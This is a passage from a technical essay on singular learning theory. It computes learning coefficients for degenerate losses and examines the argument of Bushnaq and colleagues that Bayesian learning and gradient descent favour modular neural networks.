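To find λ, substitute y = xv, where v is the slope of the line from the origin to the point (x, y). Slopes between −1 and 1 cover the part of the neighbourhood where |y| is at most |x|, and the rest gives the same result by symmetry. The loss becomes

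K = x⁶v²(1 + v²)

The factor 1 + v² lies between 1 and 2, so we can drop it by the comparison rule. The substitution distorts areas, since dx dy = |x| dx dv. Lin gives a version of the formula for products of powers that accounts for this distortion. A variable with power k in the loss and power h in the volume factor contributes (h + 1)/k, and λ is the smallest contribution. Here x contributes (1 + 1)/6 = 1/3 and v contributes (0 + 1)/2 = 1/2. So λ = 1/3 and m = 1, the effective parameter count is 2/3, and there are 4/3 degrees of freedom.

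The same substitution turns x²y² into x⁴v², where x contributes 2/4 and v contributes 1/2. These are equal, so the cross has λ = 1/2 and m = 2.

Geometers call this construction "blowing up the origin". *IMPANGA lecture notes on log canonical thresholds* (2011) apply it to polynomials in n variables whose terms all have the same total degree d. The function gets the power d and the volume factor gets the power n − 1, so the contribution is n/d. In our example, n/d is 2/6.

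Away from the origin, each arm of this cross is a quadratic valley with λ = 1/2, so the fraction comes only from the crossing. Raising the factor x² + y² to the power k gives λ = 1/(k + 2) at the origin. The number of degrees of freedom is therefore 3/2 for k = 2 and 8/5 for k = 3. This number approaches 2 as k grows, although the solutions still form a cross and the two directions still interact.

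The set of solutions therefore doesn't determine the number of degrees of freedom, but it does set a minimum. *From Global to Local* (2025) cites an observation by Lehalleur and Rimányi about the local codimension, which is the number of parameters minus the dimension of the solution set near a point. In general, half the codimension is only an upper bound on λ, so there are at least as many degrees of freedom as the solution set has dimensions. In deep linear networks, which multiply matrices with no nonlinear operations between them, λ equals this bound. λ also equals the bound for the cross, which has codimension 1 and λ = 1/2, but is below it for x²y²(x² + y²).

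Paths of solutions can also touch without crossing. Shirodkar (2026), in *Measuring Dead Directions*, considers the loss (y² − x⁴)², which is zero on the two parabolas y = x² and y = −x². The parabolas are tangent at the origin and stay close together near it, so the loss between them is low there. Substituting y = x²v gives x⁸(v² − 1)² with the volume factor x², so x contributes 3/8, which is the exact value of λ. This leaves 5/4 degrees of freedom. If the two curves crossed at an angle, λ would be 1/2.

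### Chains of weights and products of matrices

With more than two free directions, it matters how many of them can move together. Suppose a network multiplies its input by L weights in sequence and the correct output is zero. The loss is then proportional to w₁²w₂²…w_L². At the origin all L weights are free, and any L − 1 of them can move together as long as the remaining one stays at zero. By the product rule λ is 1/2, so there are L − 1 degrees of freedom, which means the interaction removes one degree of freedom for any L.

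Free directions lose more degrees of freedom when every pair of them interacts. The loss w₁²w₂² + w₁²w₃² + w₂²w₃² is zero only on the three coordinate axes, so only one parameter can move away from zero at a time. In this case λ equals n/d, which is 3/4, and the three free directions give 1.5 degrees of freedom, compared with 2 for a chain of three weights.

If the weights are matrices, free directions can interact in less obvious ways. Suppose a network multiplies its input by a 2×2 matrix B and then by a 2×2 matrix A, and the correct output is zero. When both matrices are zero, each of the eight entries is free. All four entries of A can move together while B stays at zero, and vice versa. Both matrices can also be non-zero if A maps every output of B to zero. In that case A has rank one, which takes three parameters to specify, and both columns of B must be multiples of a single vector,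 which adds two more. The eight free directions therefore provide five degrees of freedom, one more than when one matrix is held at zero. The codimension is 8 − 5 = 3, so λ = 3/2, which is also the exact value that Shirodkar lists for this network.

### Why interaction usually raises λ

Bushnaq and colleagues state that, for a given set of free directions, the effective parameter count is lowest when the directions do not interact. This follows from Lin's comparison rule if the interaction only adds to the loss. For example, w₁² + w₂²w₃² is never smaller than w₁², so its learning coefficient cannot be lower. By the addition theorem λ is 1, compared with 1/2 for w₁² alone, so the interaction between w₂ and w₃ has removed one of the two degrees of freedom.

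However, interaction need not add to the loss if another parameter can offset it. An example is the loss (w₁ − w₂w₃)². At the origin w₂ and w₃ are each free, and they interact by the definition because moving both raises the loss. But moving w₁ to w₂w₃ returns the loss to zero, so the solutions form a curved two-dimensional surface and the model keeps both degrees of freedom. With z = w₁ − w₂w₃ as a new coordinate, the loss is z² and λ is 1/2.

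The claim holds whenever the loss rises quadratically in all the directions that are not free. If there are r such directions, non-interacting free directions give λ = r/2. This is the lowest possible value, because the Hessian has rank r and λ is never less than half the rank. For each setting of the free parameters, let g be the lowest loss that can be reached by adjusting the others. In suitable coordinates the loss is a sum of r squares plus g, so the interaction raises λ by exactly the learning coefficient of g. For (w₁ − w₂w₃)², g is zero and the interaction does not raise λ. For w₁² + w₂²w₃², g is the cross-shaped loss w₂²w₃², and the interaction raises λ by 1/2, the equivalent of one degree of freedom.

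If some of the other directions are flatter than quadratic, the claim can fail. Take a model with five parameters whose only output is

w₁² + w₂² + w₃² − u₁u₂

and let the correct output be zero. At the origin u₁ and u₂ are each free, and they interact. Without the term u₁u₂ the two directions would not interact, and the squared error would be (w₁² + w₂² + w₃²)². It stays below ε while the three w's lie in a ball of radius ε^(1/4), so λ would be 3/4. When the term is present, it can cancel the squares, and the solutions form a four-dimensional surface through the origin. At any other point of this surface the loss rises quadratically in a single direction, and λ is 1/2. Blowing up the origin gives the larger fraction 5/4, so λ is 1/2 there too. The interaction has increased the number of degrees of freedom from 3.5 to 4.

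This could not happen over the complex numbers. *A short course on geometric motivic integration* proves that a complex threshold cannot rise when we restrict a function to a smooth hypersurface, and setting u₁ and then u₂ to zero amounts to two such restrictions. For complex parameters, the three squares can cancel each other even when u₁ and u₂ are zero, so the threshold is 1/2 with or without the interaction.

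### The choice of baseline

In most of these comparisons, interaction between free directions makes a model less degenerate. Interaction between parameters often does the opposite. The table compares losses on the square where both parameters lie between −1 and 1:

| Loss | Solutions | λ | Degrees of freedom | Area with loss below 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | whole square | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| x²y²(x² + y²) | cross | 1/3 | 4/3 | 0.46 |
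| x²y² | cross | 1/2 | 1 | 0.22 |
| x² | line | 1/2 | 1 | 0.04 |
| x² + y² | point | 1 | 0 | 0.0003 |

The bowl x² + y² has independent parameters and no free directions. In the cross x²y², the parameters interact through multiplication, which creates two free directions, because x has no effect when y is zero and y has no effect when x is zero. These two directions also interact, so they provide only one degree of freedom instead of two. The cross therefore has one more degree of freedom than the bowl and about 700 times the bowl's low-loss area. It has one fewer than a flat loss, on which x and y are free together, and about an eighteenth of the flat loss's low-loss area.

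Shirodkar's procedure for finding λ has to distinguish products from sums, so it holds one parameter at various non-zero values and measures how strongly the model responds to changes in the other. For the cross, fixing y = b leaves the loss b²x², so doubling b quadruples the curvature along x. For the bowl, the curvature along x doesn't depend on b. The procedure then applies the addition theorem to sums and the product rule, which takes the smallest contribution, to products. For example, the contributions 1/4 and 1/6 give λ = 5/12 for x⁴ + y⁶ and λ = 1/6 for x⁴y⁶. The smallest of several positive numbers is less than their sum, so in this comparison the interacting parameters always give the more degenerate model.

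The procedure recovered the exact learning coefficient λ for all twelve constructed losses in which single parameters combined as products, sums or mixtures of the two. It failed on all five networks that multiply matrices. For the pair of 2×2 matrices, it treated the eight entries as independent and returned λ = 4 instead of 3/2. For a network with three matrices, it treated all sixteen entries as one product and returned 1/2 instead of 2. Testing individual weights for interaction is therefore not enough to find λ in a network with ordinary layers.

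The claim that interaction reduces degeneracy thus applies only to networks with the same free directions, and only under the conditions above. Interaction can also create free directions. For example, an unused neuron has free incoming weights only because the network multiplies them by the outgoing ones. If the incoming and outgoing weights contributed separate quadratic terms to the loss, none of them would be free.

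## The argument that modular networks are more degenerate

A module is a part of a network whose variables affect each other much more than they affect the rest of the network. Free directions in separate modules have few ways to interact, so a modular network might keep more degrees of freedom than one whose parts all depend on each other. If learning also favours degenerate solutions, it would tend to produce modular networks, which researchers could hope to understand one module at a time.

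### Origins of the idea

In 2022, Bushnaq, Callum McDougall and Avery began a project on "selection theorems" for modularity, with the AI safety researcher John Wentworth as their mentor. A selection theorem would state which internal structures a process such as evolution or training favours. One of their hypotheses was that modular solutions lie in broader basins. A basin is the low-loss region around a solution, and it is broad if the parameters can move far, or in many directions, before the loss rises.

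Wentworth gave the intuition in *Principles for alignment agency projects* (2022). Suppose a network consists of two modules that each have a lot going on inside but are connected only by a narrow interface. There should be many ways to change the inside of a module without changing what passes through the interface. Such changes don't affect the network's behaviour, so a modular network should have many free directions.

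A commenter named Steven objected that the same reasoning applies to a network with no modular structure. We can treat the whole network as one module whose interface is its inputs and outputs, and there should be many ways to change its inside too. A member of the project agreed that a step was missing. The argument favours modularity only if two modules with n/2 parameters each have more freedom than a single module with n parameters. They might have less, because the behaviour has to stay the same in two places instead of one. For example, if the correct outputs impose 100 independent constraints on 1,000 parameters, 900 free directions remain. Also requiring the signals between two halves of the network to stay the same might add 20 constraints, which would leave 880.

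The project member preferred a different explanation. Modules pass on only small summaries of what they compute, and the mathematics available at the time suggested that networks that discard information have broader basins.

### Counting independent features

That mathematics came from *Information Loss --> Basin flatness* (2022). In a network with N parameters, one output and k training examples, where N is larger than k, keeping the output on one example unchanged imposes one constraint on the parameters. The parameter settings that preserve all k outputs therefore usually form a surface with N − k dimensions. The surface can have more dimensions only if the constraints overlap, meaning that the gradients of the k outputs with respect to the parameters are linearly dependent. This is more likely when the network discards information early. If two inputs produce the same activations in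 some layer, every parameter after that layer affects both outputs in the same way, so the two gradients can differ only in their entries for the parameters before it.

McDougall, Avery and Bushnaq (2022), in *Basin broadness depends on the size and number of orthogonal features*, described the same dependence in terms of what the network computes. At a solution with perfect loss, the entry of the Hessian for parameters θ_j and θ_k is proportional to

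Σ (∂f/∂θ_j)(∂f/∂θ_k)

where f is the network's output and the sum runs over the training inputs. They treat each derivative as a feature, a function of the input that the network uses. Their example is f(x) = θ₀ + θ₁x + θ₂cos x, whose features are 1, x and cos x. If the training inputs are varied enough, these features are linearly independent, the loss curves in three directions and λ = 3/2. But suppose every training input is either −1 or 1. Then cos x is always 0.54, and the network can't distinguish it from a constant. Raising θ₂ by 1 and lowering θ₀ by 0.54 leaves every output unchanged, so λ falls to 1. The number of independent features is the number of directions in which the loss curves, and the size of the features determines how steeply it curves.

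In the comments, Spencer Becker-Kahn raised two objections. One was that real networks usually have many outputs, so the formula must include the second derivatives of the loss with respect to those outputs, and its entries are no longer simple products of features. Bushnaq replied that common loss functions only weight some outputs more than others, and Becker-Kahn accepted that the point mattered less than it had first seemed. The softmax loss of a language model does mix the outputs, but this mostly changes the size of the curvatures. It adds flat directions only where a parameter change shifts all the scores for an input by the same amount.

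Becker-Kahn's other objection was that McDougall and colleagues seemed to call any derivative of the output a feature. In their example the output is linear in the parameters, so the derivatives are recognisable functions that stay the same as the parameters change. This is not true in general. For a weight in an early layer, the derivative is an activation multiplied by the output's sensitivity to the neuron the weight feeds into. Bushnaq answered that he used "feature" as interpretability researchers usually do, to mean the activation of a neuron or of a combination of neurons. For very small parameter changes, a deep network behaves like a single linear layer built on such functions. He granted that the calculation was a hint and not a derivation.

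Becker-Kahn also criticized *Information Loss --> Basin flatness* more generally, commenting that its mathematics consists of simple, well-known facts about smooth functions, so it would be surprising if it led to a substantial discovery about deep learning. The mathematics doesn't refer to modules, and applying it to them seems to suggest that modular networks are less degenerate. McDougall and colleagues note that features which depend on different parts of the input tend to be independent, while features which depend on the same parts are more likely to overlap. Two modules that take separate inputs should therefore have a narrower basin.

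### The argument of 2024

Bushnaq and colleagues later based the case for modularity on interaction between free directions. Their argument has five premises:

1. A module has free directions of its own, along which its parameters can change without changing what the network computes.
2. If two modules are not connected, moving along a free direction in one cannot stop a direction in the other from being free.
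3. If two modules are connected, it can.
4. Interaction removes degrees of freedom, so, all else equal, a network whose modules interact little or not at all has a lower learning coefficient.
5. Learning favours solutions with lower learning coefficients.

The paper concludes that learning is biased towards modular networks. It describes the argument as heuristic and acknowledges that in any particular case a non-modular network may have the lower learning coefficient. Unlike Wentworth's story, the argument compares modular and non-modular networks, because it considers what happens to a given set of free directions when the modules are connected and when they are not.

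Every ReLU network has the rescaling freedom of its neurons, however they are connected, so this freedom cannot make modular networks more degenerate than others. The argument therefore depends on free directions that exist only at particular solutions, such as the incoming weights of an unused neuron.

The fourth premise also has exceptions, such as the loss (w₁ − w₂w₃)², where interaction removes no degrees of freedom.

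### Three groups of parameters

To make the argument precise, Bushnaq and colleagues consider a network with two parallel modules. Each reads its own part of the input and produces its own part of the output. They assign every direction in the network's activation space to one module or the other, and this divides the parameters into three groups:

- θ₁, the parameters that connect activations within module 1
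- θ₂, the parameters that connect activations within module 2
- θ₁₂, the parameters that connect activations of one module to activations of the other

The behavioural loss then has three parts:

L_B = L₁(θ₁) + L₂(θ₂) + L₁₂(θ₁, θ₂, θ₁₂)

The last part contains everything that doesn't depend on one module alone. In a network with unconnected modules, every parameter in θ₁₂ is zero. As long as we keep them at zero, L₁₂ is zero too, and the loss is a sum of two terms that share no parameters. The modules' learning coefficients and degrees of freedom then add, by the addition theorem.

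This result is exact only on the slice of parameter space where θ₁₂ = 0. In a real network, the parameters between the modules can also change during training. Bushnaq and colleagues say that moving them away from zero may open up more free directions, which may interact with those inside the modules. They also say that their argument does not determine how much these parameters add to the effective parameter count.

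In a small example, the parameters between modules remove the advantage in λ entirely. Suppose module 1 has a parameter a and computes a hidden value ax₁ that doesn't affect module 1's output. A weight c between the modules passes this value to module 2, which multiplies it by its own parameter b and adds the result, abcx₁, to its output. In the original network a and b are both zero, so this term is zero whatever c is.

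If we hold c at 0, the modules are not connected, so a and b have two degrees of freedom and λ = 0. If we hold c at 1, the loss is proportional to a²b², the cross-shaped loss, so there is one degree of freedom and λ = 1/2. The connection removes one degree of freedom, as the argument predicts. But if c can vary too, the loss is proportional to a²b²c². By the product rule, the local learning coefficient is then 1/2 at both the unconnected solution, where c = 0, and the connected one, where c = 1.

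| | Unconnected (c = 0) | Connected (c = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| c held fixed | λ = 0, m = 1 | λ = 1/2, m = 2 |
| c free to vary | λ = 1/2, m = 3 | λ = 1/2, m = 2 |

The unconnected solution still has the higher multiplicity, so a Bayesian learner prefers it, but only slightly. With a trillion data points the odds are about 28 to 1, up to a constant factor, compared with about 36,000 to 1 if c is fixed.

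In large networks, most parameters may lie between modules, and the exact result does not cover those parameters. If we divide the neurons in each layer equally among k modules, only 1/k of the weights between two layers connect neurons in the same module. With two modules, half the weights run between modules, and with ten, 90 percent do.

### Modular and mixed wiring in a linear network

A network that copies two inputs to two outputs shows how much these weights can contribute. It has two linear layers, which multiply the inputs by a 2×2 matrix A and then by a 2×2 matrix B. In the modular solution, both matrices are the identity, so each input has its own path to its output. The two weights in each module must multiply to 1. This is one constraint, so each module has λ = 1/2 and the two together have λ = 1.

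If the four weights between the modules can also vary, BA must equal the identity matrix. This puts four independent constraints on eight weights, so λ = 2. Half of the four effective parameters therefore come from weights that are zero in the modular solution.

The same function has many other solutions, because A can be any invertible matrix as long as B is its inverse. For instance, A can mix the two inputs so that every hidden neuron depends on both, and B can then separate them. The four constraints are independent at all these solutions, modular or not, so λ is always 2 and gives no reason to prefer the modular wiring.

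Bushnaq and colleagues could reply that the mixed network is modular as well. They assign directions in activation space to modules, and a direction may combine several neurons, so the mixed network also consists of two separate paths in a suitable basis for the hidden layer. This is a good reply for linear layers, but it changes what the argument can predict. Even if learning favours modularity in this sense, the modules need not be separate sets of neurons, and we have to find the right basis before we can find them. A ReLU after each hidden neuron would rule out most of the mixed solutions, because we can't generally undo a mixture once the ReLU has set some of the values to zero.

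### Computing something once or twice

The addition theorem gives the learning coefficient of a modular network in terms of its modules, but doesn't compare it with the coefficient of a network that performs the same task in another way. Bushnaq and colleagues concede that modularity could raise the effective parameter count for a reason their argument leaves out, but say they know of no compelling reason why non-modular networks would have such an advantage.

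One possible reason is that two outputs may need the same intermediate result. A network with ten inputs, two hidden ReLU neurons, two outputs and no biases has 24 weights. Suppose both outputs should equal the same function, which a single hidden neuron can compute. In the modular solution, each output has its own neuron. Each neuron has ten incoming weights that must be correct up to rescaling, so the effective parameter count is 20 and λ = 10.

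In the shared solution, one neuron feeds both outputs and the other has outgoing weights of zero. The neuron in use has ten incoming and two outgoing weights, and the rescaling symmetry removes one degree of freedom, which leaves 11 effective parameters. The unused neuron adds two, because its two outgoing weights must stay at zero while its ten incoming weights are free. The total is 13, so λ = 6.5. A Bayesian learner with enough data would strongly prefer the shared solution.

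This can't happen in the setup of Bushnaq and colleagues, because their two modules read separate inputs and share no intermediate results. But real networks often compute something once and use it several times. In the image classifier InceptionV1, for example, the same edge detectors help detect wheels, faces and buildings. We could treat such a detector as its own module, but it would then be connected to many others.

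Reuse also matters for a broader hypothesis about training. By early 2026 some researchers were describing deep learning as a search for simple programs, meaning solutions composed of small steps that each use only a few inputs. This view faces a difficulty because programs are discrete but a network's parameters change continuously, so it's unclear when a network gains or loses a step. Degeneracy offers a partial answer. A neuron with no effect on the output is effectively absent, so a network can change its effective size by moving towards or away from degenerate solutions.

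If this is right, a low learning coefficient may indicate a short program. A short program is likely to be compositional, but it also saves space by calling the same subroutine from many places. A preference for low coefficients could then produce recognisable parts with many connections between them, whereas the argument of Bushnaq and colleagues implies few or weak ones. To decide between these possibilities, researchers would need to define what it means for a region of parameter space to contain a particular program, and nobody had given a general definition by early 2026.

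### The supply of modular solutions

Learning can favour modular solutions only if some of them fit the data well. Bushnaq and colleagues note that their argument could fail if none do. If the best modular solution has a higher loss than the best non-modular one, a Bayesian learner with enough data prefers the non-modular solution, however degenerate the modular one is.

Bushnaq and colleagues also consider the possibility that non-modular solutions greatly outnumber modular ones. A Bayesian learner sums the weight of all solutions of each kind, so greater numbers can compensate for a higher learning coefficient. If there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ times as many non-modular solutions, and they are otherwise comparable, their combined free energy falls by 693. With a million data points, the modular solutions would need a learning coefficient lower by about 50 to compensate. This reduction in free energy does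 not grow with the amount of data, so a difference in learning coefficient eventually outweighs it, but that may take an unrealistic amount of data.

When the solutions form a continuous family, the modular ones may be a vanishing fraction of it. In the network that copies two inputs, the solutions form a four-dimensional surface, since we can choose the four entries of A. The solutions that send each input through its own hidden neuron form two-dimensional surfaces within it. All these solutions have the same λ and m, and a Bayesian learner with a smooth prior gives the modular ones zero probability.

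### From Bayesian learning to gradient descent

The argument assumes that learning favours low learning coefficients. This is a theorem about Bayesian learners, and it concerns the training loss, whereas the rest of the argument concerns the behavioural loss. The two losses are the same if a network is trained on squared error and fits every example perfectly, but otherwise their learning coefficients can differ.

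Gradient descent also selects solutions differently from a Bayesian learner, which weights a solution by the volume of good parameter settings around it. Gradient descent follows the slope down from a starting point, so its chance of reaching a solution depends on how many starting points lead there. McDougall and colleagues suggest that gradient descent is more likely to find a broad basin because a broad basin is easier to reach by chance. This is plausible, but the learning coefficient describes only the bottom of a basin, and most starting points are far from the bottom.

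For example, suppose a loss with one parameter has two minima of equal depth, one quartic (λ = 1/4) and one quadratic (λ = 1/2), and 10 percent of starting points lead to the quartic one. With a million data points, the Bayesian posterior puts about 32 times as much probability near the quartic minimum as near the quadratic one, up to a constant factor. Gradient descent from a random starting point reaches the quartic minimum only 10 percent of the time, however much data there is. It also converges more slowly there, with the excess loss eventually falling as 1/t² in training time t, while near the quadratic minimum it falls exponentially.

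Stochastic gradient descent is noisy because each step uses a different batch of data, and the noise could carry a network along a valley towards more degenerate solutions. But the noise depends on the errors that remain. If a network trained on squared error fits every example perfectly, the gradient is zero on every batch, so the network stops at the first such solution it reaches, even if a more degenerate one is nearby. McDougall and colleagues assume this situation in their calculation. Many training methods also penalise large weights, which keeps the parameters moving towards smaller weights, but these may not have lower λ.

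Gradient-based training can select among solutions with nearly the same training loss, as the argument requires. For example, small networks that learn addition modulo a fixed number first memorise the training examples, and much later switch to a trigonometric algorithm that also works on new examples. However, these networks were trained with a penalty on large weights, which may explain the switch without any preference for degeneracy. The bracket experiments of Wang and Murfet are more direct evidence, since they changed the learning coefficients and observed a shift in which algorithm the networks learned. But they compared two particular algorithms, not modular networks with non-modular ones.

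*Information Loss --> Basin flatness* reports experiments that went against the premise, using very small networks with about 20 parameters and four data points. Training was expected to favour solutions that lie on surfaces with more dimensions, because more starting points should lead to them. In fact, the number of dimensions did not seem to predict well which solution training would find. Further experiments on very small datasets found that the more parameters a network had relative to its data, the less likely training was to reach a solution whose Hessian had less than the maximum possible rank. The suggested explanation was that additional parameters made basins that are less flat more available. If the same is true of non-modular solutions in large networks, training could find them more often than modular ones, even if each modular solution is more degenerate.

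## What happens when modules are connected

Parts of a real network usually pass values to each other, so the addition theorem does not apply to them directly. Bushnaq and colleagues extend their argument to two modules, where the second uses values that the first computes. They conclude that each connection removes some degrees of freedom, and that weak connections remove fewer than strong ones. Their method for two connected modules gives an upper bound on the learning coefficient λ, which in some networks is far above the true value, although they present it as exact.

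### Mediating nodes and the constrained loss

A mediating node is an activation inside one module that another module takes as input. If module 1 contains mediating nodes, it connects to the rest of the network through its inputs, its outputs and these nodes. Some parameter changes inside module 1 leave its outputs and mediating nodes the same. These changes have no effect outside module 1, so they cannot stop a direction in module 2 from being free.

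For example, suppose module 1 multiplies its input by a₁ and then by a₂, where both weights are originally 1, and its own output doesn't depend on the result. If no other module reads the result, both weights can vary freely, which gives two degrees of freedom. If module 2 reads it, the product a₁a₂ has to stay at 1. We can still raise a₁ and lower a₂ to match, so one degree of freedom remains.

A single node can also remove many degrees of freedom, because its value on each input in the data has to stay the same. If the node is a weighted sum of ten independent inputs, all ten weights have to stay fixed.

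To count the degrees of freedom that remain, Bushnaq and colleagues define a constrained loss for module 1:

L₁,C(θ₁) = L₁(θ₁) + (1/n) Σᵢ Σₓ (vᵢ(x; θ₁) − vᵢ*(x))²

Here L₁ is the part of the behavioural loss that depends only on module 1, vᵢ(x; θ₁) is the value of the i-th mediating node on input x, and vᵢ*(x) is its value in the original network. The added terms penalise any change in a mediating node's value. They are never negative, so by the comparison rule the constrained coefficient λ₁,C is at least as high as the coefficient of L₁ alone.

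The paper then claims that, when the weights between the modules are held at their original values, the effective parameter count of the whole network is 2(λ₁,C + λ₂), where λ₂ is the coefficient of module 2 when the mediating nodes keep their original values. This claim covers connections from module 1 to module 2. For connections in both directions, the paper suggests a second constrained loss for module 2.

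### Why freezing each module is not enough

Measuring each module's coefficient with the other module frozen, then adding the results without any constraint, is simpler but can give too low a total. Ji and colleagues give the example of a model that outputs a + b − ab, where a and b are both originally 1. If either parameter is 1, the output is 1 whatever the other parameter is, so each acts as a backup for the other. With b frozen at 1, a is free and its coefficient is 0. The same is true of b with a frozen, so the total is 0. But when both can vary, the output differs from 1 by (1 − a)(1 − b), so the squared error is the cross-shaped loss and the model's λ is 1/2.

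The constrained loss corrects this. If we treat a as a mediating node in module 1 and b as the parameter of module 2, the constrained loss is (a − 1)², which gives λ₁,C = 1/2. Module 2 has λ₂ = 0, because b has no effect while a stays at 1. The sum is 1/2, which is the correct learning coefficient. However, the addition theorem would give a multiplicity of 1, and the correct multiplicity is 2.

### The sum is an upper bound

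In general, λ is at most λ₁,C + λ₂. Suppose the parameters of both modules change. We can split the change in module 2's output into two steps. The first step changes module 2's own parameters while the nodes keep their original values, and the second changes the nodes. In a bounded region of parameters, the second step changes the output by at most a constant K times the change in the nodes. The square of a sum of two terms is at most twice the sum of their squares, so the behavioural loss L_B satisfies

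L_B ≤ L₁ + 2L₂ + 2K² × (mean squared change in the nodes) ≤ C (L₁,C + L₂)

for some constant C. The expression on the right is a sum over independent parameter blocks. The bound then follows from the addition theorem and Lin's comparison rule. For connections in both directions, we can repeat the argument layer by layer with both constrained losses.

The true coefficient can be lower than the bound because module 2 can compensate for changes in module 1. Suppose module 1 multiplies its input by a, module 2 multiplies the result by c, and both weights are originally 1. The behavioural loss is proportional to

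(ca − 1)²

The constrained loss of module 1 is (a − 1)², with coefficient 1/2. With a fixed at 1, the loss of module 2 is (c − 1)², also with coefficient 1/2, so the two coefficients sum to 1. But the solutions of the connected network form the curve c = 1/a, and the loss rises quadratically away from it, so the network's λ is 1/2. If both weights lie between 0.5 and 2, the region with loss below 0.0001 has an area of 0.028, about 90 times the area for (a − 1)² + (c − 1)².

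Bushnaq and colleagues are right that free directions of the constrained loss do not interact with free directions of module 2, but these may not be all the free directions. In the example, neither weight is free while the other stays fixed, but the two can move together.

In this case, connecting the modules removes no degrees of freedom. If module 2 received a fixed input instead of module 1's result, a would be free and c would contribute 1/2, so λ would also be 1/2. A connection can even make a network more degenerate. For example, if u₁ comes from module 1 in the earlier model with output w₁² + w₂² + w₃² − u₁u₂, and the other parameters belong to module 2, the connecting term −u₁u₂ lowers λ from 3/4 to 1/2.

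The argument for modularity works only if connections raise λ. An upper bound limits how large the increase can be but cannot show that there is one. The bound still supports the paper's more modest claim that modules connected through a single variable have an effective parameter count only slightly higher than unconnected modules, if keeping that variable fixed constrains few parameters.

The sum is exact if changes in the mediating nodes always change the output and changes in module 2's parameters cannot produce the same effect. For example, if module 2 outputs both the value it receives and c times that value, the loss is (a − 1)² + (ca − 1)². Changing c can no longer cancel the effect of a change in a, and λ is 1, which equals the sum.

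### Modules in series

In a long chain of modules, compensation can make the sum far too high. Consider a chain of L weights whose product should be 1. The constrained losses contribute 1/2 for each weight, or L/2 in total, but the actual loss depends only on the product, so λ is 1/2 for any L. Relatedly, Bushnaq and colleagues write elsewhere in their paper that linear transitions "do not cost anything" in effective parameters.

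If the correct product is zero and every weight is zero, the sum is exact for a chain of any length. Only the first weight has a non-zero input, so it is the only weight whose constrained loss depends on its value. It contributes 1/2 and the others contribute nothing, so the sum is 1/2, which is also the value given by the product rule.

If the modules exchange several values, we need matrices, and for linear networks Aoyagi gives the exact answer. Suppose a network with p inputs and q outputs computes a linear map of rank r, which means that its outputs depend on r independent combinations of the inputs. If the narrowest layer has exactly r nodes, then

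λ = r(p + q − r)/2

regardless of how many other layers there are and how wide they are. Now cut the network at the narrow layer, so that it consists of two modules with r mediating nodes between them. Keeping the nodes fixed imposes pr constraints on module 1, and module 2 has to satisfy qr constraints of its own. The constrained sum is therefore r(p + q)/2, which is too high by r²/2.

The excess is r² effective parameters because module 2 can undo any invertible linear mixing of the r node values, as in the network that copies two inputs, and such a mixing is an r×r matrix with r² entries. With ten inputs and ten outputs, the sum gives 20 effective parameters instead of the correct 19 for one mediating node, 40 instead of 36 for two nodes, and 200 instead of 100 for ten nodes. The sum is therefore nearly right for modules connected by few nodes, which best fit the definition of a module.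 With a ReLU on each value that module 2 receives, module 2 can usually undo only a rescaling of each value, so the excess falls from r² to r.

In these linear examples, letting the weights between the modules vary also doesn't change λ. Inserting a weight w into the chain gives the loss (cwa − 1)², which still has λ = 1/2. Inserting a matrix between two linear modules with r mediating nodes likewise leaves λ unchanged.

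If no layer is as narrow as the rank, Aoyagi's formula is more complicated. The effective parameter count is still the codimension of the set of solutions, for which Pepin Lehalleur and Rimányi (2024), in *Geometry of fibers of the multiplication map of deep linear neural networks*, give an explicit formula. The table gives this count for networks in which every layer has ten nodes:

| Weight matrices | Parameters | Effective parameters, rank 0 | Rank 5 | Rank 10 |
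|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 200 | 75 | 94 | 100 |
| 3 | 300 | 67 | 92 | 100 |
| 5 | 500 | 60 | 90 | 100 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 55 | 90 | 100 |

At full rank, additional layers do not increase the number of effective parameters, because each new matrix can vary freely as long as the others compensate for it. If we treated every layer as a module and added the constrained coefficients, we would count 1,000 effective parameters for the network with ten matrices instead of 100.

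At lower ranks, additional layers reduce the effective parameter count. For two matrices and rank 0, the most common solutions have a first matrix of rank 5 and a second matrix that maps its five-dimensional output to zero. These conditions impose 25 and 50 constraints, which gives a count of 75. With more layers, the network can spread the loss of information over several matrices. For rank 0, the count stops falling once there are as many matrices as nodes per layer. Pepin Lehalleur and Rimányi also prove that the count for rank 0 depends on the widths of the layers but not on their order.

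This effect also occurs in some nonlinear networks. Sergeant-Perthuis and colleagues computed exact coefficients for small networks with polynomial activations and weights shared across layers, and found that λ can decrease as the number of layers grows.

Ji and colleagues prove a similar upper bound for the sampling estimate of λ when the loss is quadratic. They estimate the coefficient of each component with the others frozen. The joint estimate is at most the sum of these estimates, and the two are equal if the components are uncoupled. Freezing doesn't invalidate the bound here because a quadratic loss has no cross-shaped terms like the one in the backup example. In Pythia-1B, the joint estimate for the eight attention heads of the first layer was 5.8 percent below the sum, so the heads overlap only slightly by this measure. But these heads operate in parallel, so the result doesn't measure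 how much modules in series compensate for each other.

### The strength of a connection

So far we have assumed that a module either reads a node or does not. In a trained network, most connections have nonzero weights, many of them small. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore ask which removes more degrees of freedom, one strong connection between two modules or two weak ones.

Suppose each mediating node connects to module 2 through a single weight w. If the node's value changes by a small amount δ, the input to module 2 changes by wδ and the loss rises in proportion to w²δ². The constrained loss therefore multiplies the penalty for changing the node by w².

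At a loss cutoff ε, the penalty w² × (mean squared change in the node) has to stay below ε. This is the same as requiring the mean squared change to stay below ε/w². A weak connection thus has the same effect as a strong one at a more generous cutoff. Suppose a connection of weight 1 removes g degrees of freedom, so that it reduces the low-loss volume by a factor of ε^(g/2). A connection of weight w then reduces the volume by a factor of (ε/w²)^(g/2). If we write this factor as a power of ε, the exponent is half of

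g × (1 − 2 log w / log ε)

and this is the number of degrees of freedom that the paper says the connection removes. It applies to weights between √ε and 1. At or below √ε, the connection has too little effect to matter at this cutoff, and it counts as zero.

With ε = 0.0001, connections of weight 1, 0.1 and 0.01 count as 1, 1/2 and 0 times g. Two connections of weight 0.1 are therefore equivalent to one of weight 1. In general, one connection of weight w is equivalent to two of weights w₁ and w₂ if

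log(w/√ε) = log(w₁/√ε) + log(w₂/√ε)

A connection counts in proportion to the logarithm of its strength, measured in units of √ε. Two connections of weight 0.1 count the same as one of weight 1 only when the cutoff ε is 10⁻⁴. At ε = 10⁻⁸, each connection of weight 0.1 counts as 3/4 of a connection of weight 1, so two of them count for more than one connection of weight 1.

### Volume and slope

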